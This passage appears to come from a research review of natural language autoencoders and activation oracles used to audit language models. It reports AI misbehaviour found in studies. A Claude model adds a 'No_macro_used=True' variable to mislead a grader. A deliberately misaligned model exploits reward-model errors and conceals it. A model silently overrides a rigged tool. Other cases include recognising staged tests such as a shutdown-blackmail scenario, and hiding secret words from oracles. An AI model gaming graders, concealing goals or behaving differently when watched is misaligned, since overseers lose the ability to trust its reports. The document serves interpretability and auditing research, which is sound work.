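The denominator is the error from always predicting the average activation $\bar{h}$. An FVE of 0 means that reconstructions from the descriptions are no more accurate than this average, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Suppose two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally common. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor rebuilds them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the squared error is 0.18 for each, and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. The descriptions clearly distinguish the two activations but lose some detail.

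Plain copies of the target model are a poor starting point because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation as a token and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At this stage, the descriptions imitate Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what the target model represents.

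Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions without using any summaries. The verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained differently because the reconstruction error reaches the verbaliser only through the words it chooses. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives a reward equal to the negative of its reconstruction error. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary error correction. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs the paper evaluates.

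### Why training does not require readable or true text

The objective measures only how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the text can score well without being accurate. If the verbaliser wrote "Tuesday" for every activation from a French text, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Tuesday" into such an activation, the reconstruction error would be as low as with the word "French". In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

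The verbaliser could also copy the text that the target model had read, since the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it. NLA descriptions do sometimes quote the text. The verbaliser can't copy all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the activations in training come from longer passages, but it can still copy the most useful parts.

The warm start teaches the verbaliser to write readable, ordinary English, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from drifting too far from that style. The writing still gets worse as training goes on. Neither step ensures that the verbaliser's statements are true, because a false detail can increase the reward if it happens to improve the reconstruction. The verbaliser does often produce false details about the input text.

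Chalnev independently developed a similar pair of models. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from that system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

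A description is more credible if editing it changes the target model's behaviour as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began that line. An earlier study found that Haiku 3.5 also prepares its rhyme at this point.

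The researchers rewrote the description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and subtracting one from the other gave a direction for the edit:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

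The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the activation's length. For instance, if the original description gives a rebuilt activation of (0.6, 0.2) and the edited one gives (0.2, 0.5), then $\Delta$ is (−0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a real activation of (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, becomes (0.4, 0.9).

The reconstructor misses part of every activation, but subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share. Using the difference therefore avoids some of the error introduced by inserting the edited reconstruction directly. Direct insertion did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

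At intervention strengths of 0.5 and above, no completions ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse". Some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, possibly because the plan is spread over several tokens or the model relies more on another layer.

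The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the edit may have produced this result by making the model more likely to write that word, without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at a single token of the system prompt and applied the resulting direction. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. The edit contained no odd number, so it had to act through something like the model's information about the reward. But the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and apparently cannot be reproduced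 through Anthropic's public service.

### Tracing replies in Russian to faulty data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language for no apparent reason. In one such conversation, the NLA described the user as probably a native Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

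The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions named the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbaliser did not just tend to bring up languages in general.

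The model seemed to focus so heavily on the user's "real" language that the researchers suspected a problem in its training data. If someone had translated a Russian question into English but left the answer in Russian, the model would learn to detect faint signs of a Russian speaker and answer in Russian. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. The descriptions were useful even if some of their sentences were inaccurate, because they suggested a cause that the researchers could check in the data. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test that cause more directly.

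During the same audit, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and this feature influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

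### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The researchers didn't know the right answer beforehand in these investigations, so they couldn't measure how often an NLA leads to it. To measure that, they used a version of Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had deliberately misaligned. That team first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 errors supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The errors included a preference for recipes with chocolate and, more harmfully, for answers that don't recommend a doctor. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

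The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to report that the model behaved oddly because it had learned about these supposed errors and was exploiting them. Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

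| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success in 12 to 15% of runs, against under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |

The figures in the first row come from Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the behaviours. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, but only after it was trained on the invented documents.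 Here both tools were trained only on general text.

The NLA still had an advantage, because its verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned from the invented documents. When a description mentions the Oxford study, the verbaliser may have read this from the activation or supplied it from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out knowledge that the misaligned model already had. An auditor can use such a clue whatever its source, but it is weaker evidence about what that activation encodes.

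With a success rate of 12 to 15%, most audits still failed. If runs were independent and each succeeded 13% of the time, ten runs would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but someone would still have to recognise it among the others. The NLA did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd behaviours. The choice of layer also mattered, as explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

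### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers test models in staged situations. A model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use, and its output may not mention the test. In one staged scenario, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, but did not. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA's description of the model's internal states included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

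The researchers measured this more widely by generating descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and counting the response if any description indicated a test. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the figure or left it unchanged in all 11 tests.

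These percentages are useful for comparing situations but don't show how often a model recognises a test, because checking more tokens would flag more responses. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA found fewer signs than the model's written reasoning contained, probably because the randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant sentence. The NLA also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

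### What sentences add, and what they cost

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the method uses ordinary English where sparse autoencoders use a learned dictionary. A dictionary can only show which entries are active and how strongly, while a sentence can also state how they are related. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". The NLA described this variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. A person given only separate entries for "variable", "grader" and "deception" would have had to work out who was deceiving whom.

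An NLA also needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle about the user's native language in the Russian case. A direct question can also suggest its own answer, and the oracle may just guess something plausible. When the researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. Oracles are better suited to checking a specific suspicion across many activations.

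However, nobody can tell which part of an activation led a verbaliser to write a particular sentence. With a sparse autoencoder, a person can see which numbers in the activation contributed to each entry's strength, because a short formula computes it. A verbaliser's description also covers only one layer at one token, and does not show how the model computes one activation from another. Researchers can combine the two methods. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbaliser the directions of sparse autoencoder entries, and it sometimes returned reasonable labels. They call the experiment very unscientific and say they don't know why it works.

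Training an NLA takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the smaller Qwen3-8B in 10 chip-hours, and one for a model with 70 billion parameters in 90 hours on newer chips. Other groups can avoid some of this computation because Anthropic released both its training code and finished NLAs for several open models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA for Qwen3-8B trained with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, and tests of whether NLAs can reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English.

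Using an NLA takes a lot of compute too, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 250 hours to read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of anything much longer, so an investigator has to choose which tokens to examine or have another language model search the descriptions.

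Developers also release many slightly altered copies of a model, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbaliser for each copy would cost more than the audit. Auditors can often reuse an existing one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the FVE falls only a little when an NLA reads a lightly retrained copy of the model it was trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested unchanged verbalisers on 12 copies that had learned to hint at a secret word. The verbalisers' descriptions stated the word at 14 to 27% of token positions.

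## How can a translation of internal states be checked?

One objection to using a verbaliser to describe another model is that the verbaliser is itself a language model whose weights nobody can read. If people can't trust a network because it is opaque, they shouldn't trust an opaque translator either. They would need a second tool to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on without end. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the related objection that if nobody verifies the descriptions a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces, the tool brings back the problem it was meant to solve.

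The regress stops if people can check a tool against something other than another opaque tool. Someone with an early telescope could test it without understanding lenses, by reading a distant sign through it and then walking over to compare. They had weaker grounds for trusting what the telescope showed of the moon, because nobody could walk there and the moon might differ from a sign in some way that affected the telescope's accuracy.

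Activations offer few such signs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* sorts the claims in a description by what evidence would settle them. A transcript can settle whether a user asked about trademarks, but not whether the activation encodes distrust of the user or whether the model plans to mislead them. Researchers can partly address this by planting a fact in a model, so that they know what it has learned, or by changing an activation and observing the model's behavior.

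### Reading the model or guessing from the input

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. A verbaliser can likewise give right answers based on something other than what its user thinks it is reading.

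In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shortcut. They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. A verbaliser that only repeats the input is of little use, because its user already has the input.

Li and colleagues repeated a test from earlier studies with six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency. The target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the currency from the activations. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table shows average accuracy over the six kinds of facts for two 8-billion-parameter models.

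| Method | What it receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained with Pan and colleagues' method | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, without training | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The verbaliser was not given the text, so it must have got "United States" from the activations. But once it had the country, it could have supplied "dollar" from its own memory. The test therefore cannot show whether the target model had retrieved the currency.

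Li and colleagues also checked whether activations preserve enough of the text for this to work. They trained a separate model to rebuild the input from the activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. With activations from every token, that copy also averaged 0.64. The benchmark can't rule out that verbalisers work by recovering the text, though this result does not prove that they do.

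To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained target models on facts about invented people that the verbaliser had not learned. In one version, people's attributes matched what their names suggested, and the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and the figure fell to 3%. The verbaliser's answers fitted the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had been taught. In a third version, the researchers invented the attributes too, and neither the trained verbaliser nor Patchscopes gave any correct answers.

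The verbaliser could also have scored zero because the facts were missing from those activations or hard to find in them. On a related set of invented facts, a linear probe was right only 18 to 38% of the time, although each question had at most ten possible answers.

Reversing the roles avoids this difficulty. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful translator should then have scored zero, but the trained verbaliser was right in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list. Either way, they must have come from the verbaliser rather than the target.

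Verbalisers with broader training can do better. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether four activation oracles could name a model's secret word, which was one of 20. Without the activations, an oracle would have received the same input for every word and could have been right at most 5% of the time. The oracles' usual written answers named the right word in 22 to 43% of cases, so they conveyed some privileged information. Li and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to test for such information each time, but it doesn't prove that verbalisers never convey it.

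### Finding the right activation with a false description

NLAs have a built-in check, because the reconstructor must rebuild the activation from the description. A close match shows that the description contains enough information to single out the activation, but not that it is true. Similarly, someone looking for "the woman in the red coat who is waiting for her lawyer" can find her even if she is waiting for her sister.

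*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives an example closer to an NLA's output: a description stating that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt activation, regardless of which claim was true.

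Truth does affect the score a little. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims about the input from their NLAs' descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more when they removed true claims than false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, but the second suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and true claims are usually the closest. None of the removed claims were about the model's own reasoning.

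Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims instead of removing them. Let $\tilde r(z)$ be the reconstruction score of a description $z$, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and let $z_{\neg c}$ be the same description with only the claim $c$ replaced by a false alternative. The reconstruction depends on the claim if the drop

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

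exceeds a chosen threshold. Descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a score of 0.84, yet only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims passed at a threshold of 0.05. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases in a control where Dingeto knew that the activation encoded a topic. But the score survived paraphrasing and collapsed when he masked the content words, so it seems to depend mainly on the general subject of a description.

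In October 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared the two abilities in a lineup. For each of 40 conversations, the experiment took a released NLA's description of an activation as the true account and put it beside eight others. The NLA's own reconstructor $R$ acted as the judge and scored each account $c$ by how closely its rebuilt activation matched the direction of the real one, $h$:

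$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(R(c),\, h\big)$$

The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of activations from different conversations. Another language model then wrote rivals by altering one, two or four claims in the true account and leaving nearly all the other words in place. One rival changed a user's question about trademark compliance to a question about copyright. The true account won only 56 to 64% of comparisons against these rivals, where guessing would give 50%. It won 60% against rivals with a single altered claim, with a 95% interval of 47 to 73%.

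Geometry explains why small falsehoods barely increase the reconstruction error. The rebuilt activation is already about 22 degrees from the real one, and a one-token edit moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. By spherical trigonometry, such a step increases the error by only about 0.06 degrees, which matches the average increase for rival accounts with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees. The error therefore rose more for a true account in different words than for a false account in nearly the same words.

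The verbaliser and the reconstructor might also have developed a private code, such as writing "Tuesday" for French text. In the lineup study, paraphrasing by an outside model typically did little damage, so this NLA's words seem to have roughly their ordinary meanings. But 5% of the paraphrases did much more damage for no visible reason. Dingeto found private codes in all five standard training runs with small models on artificial stories and market scenes. The verbaliser wrote false words that the reconstructor trained with it relied on, and most of their effect disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor was used instead.

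The reconstructor judged the lineup with access to the real activation, which a human reader would never see, and it had trained with the verbaliser. A person may still notice something that the reconstructor ignores. The experiment also relied on the NLA's original description being true. If the original claim was false, the reconstructor was comparing two false accounts, and a result near 50% would be little evidence of whether it can recognise a true one.

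### How much of a description is invented?

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall because true claims help reconstruction more. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026) and found that false claims increased.

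They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare every claim with the text that produced the activation. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support. The last column is for Flow-NLA, an alternative training method that Lek and colleagues propose.

| Target model | Released NLA | Rerun of the usual training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
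| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The released NLAs for two larger models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, had rates of about 76%. One source text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser's description of its activation instead contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The description was correct that the text was about someone's real name, but the names were made up.

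An unsupported claim may still be true of the activation. After processing a question, a model may predict a particular answer, and a description of that prediction would have no support in the text so far. Invented names are hard to explain this way. The percentages measure agreement with the source text, as judged by one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Confabulation and bad writing got worse as reconstruction improved during training. An index combining the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96 across the three models. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The index also mixes false claims with writing defects such as unfinished sentences. Confabulation alone changed less. Late in training, the share of unsupported claims and the share of text they took up were up to 11 percentage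 points higher than at the warm start.

The descriptions became more useful over the same period. A language model that read only a description from one of the reruns picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 96 to 98% of the time. A description can convey the gist of an activation very well even when most of its individual claims lack support.

This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own advice for reading NLA output, which is to look for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, treat a description as a source of hypotheses, and confirm each hypothesis by another method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this advice works best for claims that are easy to confirm, such as those about the input, where people need it least. It is harder to apply to a production model with a hidden goal, because there is no record of the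 goal to check against. The objection seems right that such hypotheses are hard to prove, but they can still be useful if they help an investigator decide where to look, as with the untranslated Russian replies.

### When oracles are confident or silent

An activation oracle gives an answer even when it has little evidence for one, so an auditor needs to know which answers to believe. A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways of getting a confidence score from their four oracles, using 6,000 answers about secret words for each combination of method and oracle.

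Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number did not give a reliable guide to their accuracy. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of cases. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

Torrielli and colleagues got a better measure of confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and calculating the share that agreed on the most common answer. In one case, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, while the agreement method gave 75% to the correct answer and 10% to the incorrect one. The sampling needs a suitable amount of randomness, which the researchers could set using five secret words they already knew.

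The best results came from giving the oracle a list of all 20 candidate words and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and at least 90% of the more confident half of the answers were correct. In free text, the oracles had often written generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right word. Their free-text answers therefore understated how much information they had. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has neither a list of candidates nor known examples for choosing how to sample.

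Confidence scores also don't help if an oracle has learned to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained new oracles on activations from these copies. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse, rather than better, at finding "leaf".

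The effect was clearest for models that gave helpful hints and had been trained only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same hidden word. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss their hidden word. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and report "moon", and the oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

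A linear probe could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's internal states well above chance. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 also restored much of the probability it gave to the right word. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because a word present throughout training never helps it tell one correct answer from another. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one model and five words, but their result is enough to show that an oracle's failure to report hidden information is poor evidence that the model contains none. It also suggests auditing an altered model with an oracle trained on the original.

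### Interventions and agreement

Researchers can test a description of a model's internal states by changing those states and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes as its standard an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have shown that the description was wrong. The features came from a simplified substitute for the model, but the researchers measured the effect on the model's own output.

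Interventions are also limited, because each one takes considerable work and a successful one may still fit several descriptions of the internal state. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" that led Claude to choose more odd numbers is evidence that the activation influences the choice. But the model might respond the same way whether the activation encodes a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency to prefer certain numbers. Likewise, a state that seems to encode "this is a test" might encode only that the prompt looks artificial. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would need a case where they would lead to different behaviour, such as a real request in artificial wording.

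Agreement between tools is stronger evidence the more their likely mistakes differ. Two verbalisers built from the same language model may share its stereotypes about names, so they could agree on a person's country without either having read it from the activation. A linear probe does not start with these stereotypes, although it can learn misleading correlations from its training examples. When an NLA and an attribution graph both suggested that Claude had worked out its answer before using the rigged calculator, their agreement strengthened the evidence because the graph did not depend on the NLA's text.

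Looking for claims that recur across tokens is a weaker version of the same check. If a verbaliser invents a name at random, it will probably invent a different one at the next token, as it did even within its one description of Jonn Hart. A claim that recurs is less likely to be a random invention. But repetition can't remove a bias that affects every description. For example, someone's name may prompt the same false guess about their country at every token where the model is processing that person. Comparing descriptions from conversations that differ only in the name would test for this bias better than reading descriptions of more tokens from the same conversation.

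### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues tried to improve the verbaliser's training instead of checking its output afterwards. They first looked at what the usual reward can detect. When the real and rebuilt activations both have length 1, the lowest average squared error that a reconstructor can reach after reading a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that lead the verbaliser to write $z$. Suppose four activations are equally common and point right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But right and left cancel out to an average of zero, and so do all four, so the lowest possible error is 2 with or without the description. The verbaliser gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

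Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, the word "horizontal" shows that the original pointed right, so the verbaliser earns a reward for writing it. This method kept most of the gain in usefulness and reduced the share of unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points compared with the usual training. Yet 61 to 73% of claims still had no support in the text. The new reward still depends on predicting the activation, and a false statement can help with that too.

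Dingeto instead changed the target model, so that a separate tool could check some of the verbaliser's claims. His method, RECAP, attaches simple linear classifiers to a middle layer while the target model is training. Each classifier has to predict a chosen property from the activation, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

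The first term is the model's usual error in predicting text, the second is the classifiers' error, and $w$ sets how much the second counts. Training therefore pushes the model to store the chosen information where a simple probe can detect it. To make sure the model and its classifiers had not just adapted to each other, Dingeto measured success with new probes that were not used in training.

In the artificial scenes, new verbalisers stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the chosen content was which of 64 words a text contained. New probes recovered it with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model without RECAP. Any loss in language performance was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the verbaliser stated this content correctly less than half the time.

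RECAP's main benefit was therefore that it made the verbaliser's errors easier to detect. A probe distinguished the verbaliser's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, against 0.82 without RECAP. Dingeto also used a program to insert lies into descriptions while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The program avoided about 87% of the reconstruction penalty that the lies would otherwise have caused. Because the probe read the activation and not the text, it still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, whereas without RECAP it did no better than chance.

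RECAP covers only content that someone has chosen in advance, which is also the main limit of concept bottleneck models. Developers could make it easier to check whether a model represents a text as being about weapons, but they can't do the same for a goal that nobody has thought of. The method also has to be part of the target model's training, and it is unclear how well it would work on models thousands of times larger than Pythia-160M.

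### Can a weaker model translate a stronger one?

An auditor might prefer to use a small, well-tested model as the translator, since a copy of the model under investigation could share its faults. Li and colleagues ran a related test in which they used Ministral to describe activations from Llama 3. The trained verbaliser's accuracy on the six kinds of facts was between 41 and 84% when Llama 3 read its own activations, but only between 0 and 20% when Ministral read them. Patchscopes did poorly in both cases, even though the researchers had fitted a linear conversion between the two models' activations.

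This result shows that a translator can know the answers and still fail to read them from another model's activations. Ministral averaged 68% on the same questions when it could read the text, so most of its failures came from reading the activations. Better training on those activations might solve that problem. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so the result does not show what happens when the translator is weaker than the model it translates.

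A weaker translator may also lack concepts that the stronger model uses. Li and colleagues' verbalisers never produced the made-up attributes that only the target had learned, and a small model might likewise be unable to name a chess plan that only AlphaZero understands. It could perhaps describe the plan in simpler terms, as people do with unfamiliar ideas. A fair test would plant in a large model both new facts that the small model has the words for and new concepts that it doesn't. If the small model reported only the facts, it could still be useful for finding out what a stronger model knows about a particular user, but not for following how the stronger model solves problems that the small one can't.

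## Does a correct explanation of an output show that the output is true?

Even if an explanation has passed every available check and correctly describes what the model computed, the output can still be false. The X-ray network, for example, falsely reported a collapsed lung because it had detected a chest drain. If a model's predictions about a disease are almost always right, people might hope that knowing exactly how it makes them would also show how the disease works, which would give them a further reason to believe the predictions.

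Oh and Jin argue that this inference fails even if both the model and the explanation are perfect. They write $f$ for the function that links inputs to outcomes in the world, $h$ for a model trained to approximate $f$, and $g$ for an explanation of the model. In the X-ray example, $f$ takes a scan to whether the patient is ill, $h$ takes it to a score, and $g$ might be a map of the regions that raised the score. Together they form a chain:

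$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g, \qquad g = E(h)$$

Each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates, and $E$ is the method that produces the explanation. An explanation $g$ is faithful if it matches the model $h$, and the model is reliable if it predicts the outcomes of $f$. A claim about causes or mechanisms requires that $h$ arrive at those outcomes in the same way as the world does, and neither comparison tests this.

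Suppose a switch turns on both a water heater ($x_1$) and an indicator light ($x_2$). The heater makes the water hot, so $f = x_1$, but a model has learned to predict hot water from the light, so $h = x_2$.

| Situation | Heater $x_1$ | Light $x_2$ | Hot water | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch on, bulb removed (not in the data) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

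The data contain only the first two situations, so the model predicts every case in them correctly. The explanation "the prediction depends only on the light" is faithful, but the light does not produce hot water.

More data of the same kind would not help. Let $D$ be all the observations so far, and compare the hypothesis that the light heats the water with the hypothesis that the heater does:

$$\frac{P(\text{light} \mid D)}{P(\text{heater} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{light})}{P(D \mid \text{heater})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{light})}{P(\text{heater})}$$

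Both hypotheses predict the observations equally well, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds never change. Anyone who favours the heater is relying on what they already know about heaters and light bulbs. In *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, McCormick (2026) argues that this situation is usual in the kind of data where machine learning does best, which has many variables that stand in for the quantities of interest. Many incompatible mechanisms fit such data equally well, so accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are not enough to show that a researcher has found the right one.

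### From a fragile shortcut to a perfect model

Oh and Jin develop their argument through three cases, in which the model's outputs are correct over an increasingly wide range of inputs. They begin with real networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Maps of the influential regions highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. The maps were faithful, since swapping the marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer predicted it, the networks lost about half their performance.

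Testing at new hospitals exposed that shortcut, but no available test can expose the one in the second case. Suppose that sick patients lie in a different position on the table from healthy ones at every hospital where anyone can test the model. One network detects the disease and another detects only the patient's position, but they give the same answer for every patient, so their test results are identical. Data from another hospital could distinguish the two networks only if position and disease weren't linked in the same way there, which would make this an example of the first case.

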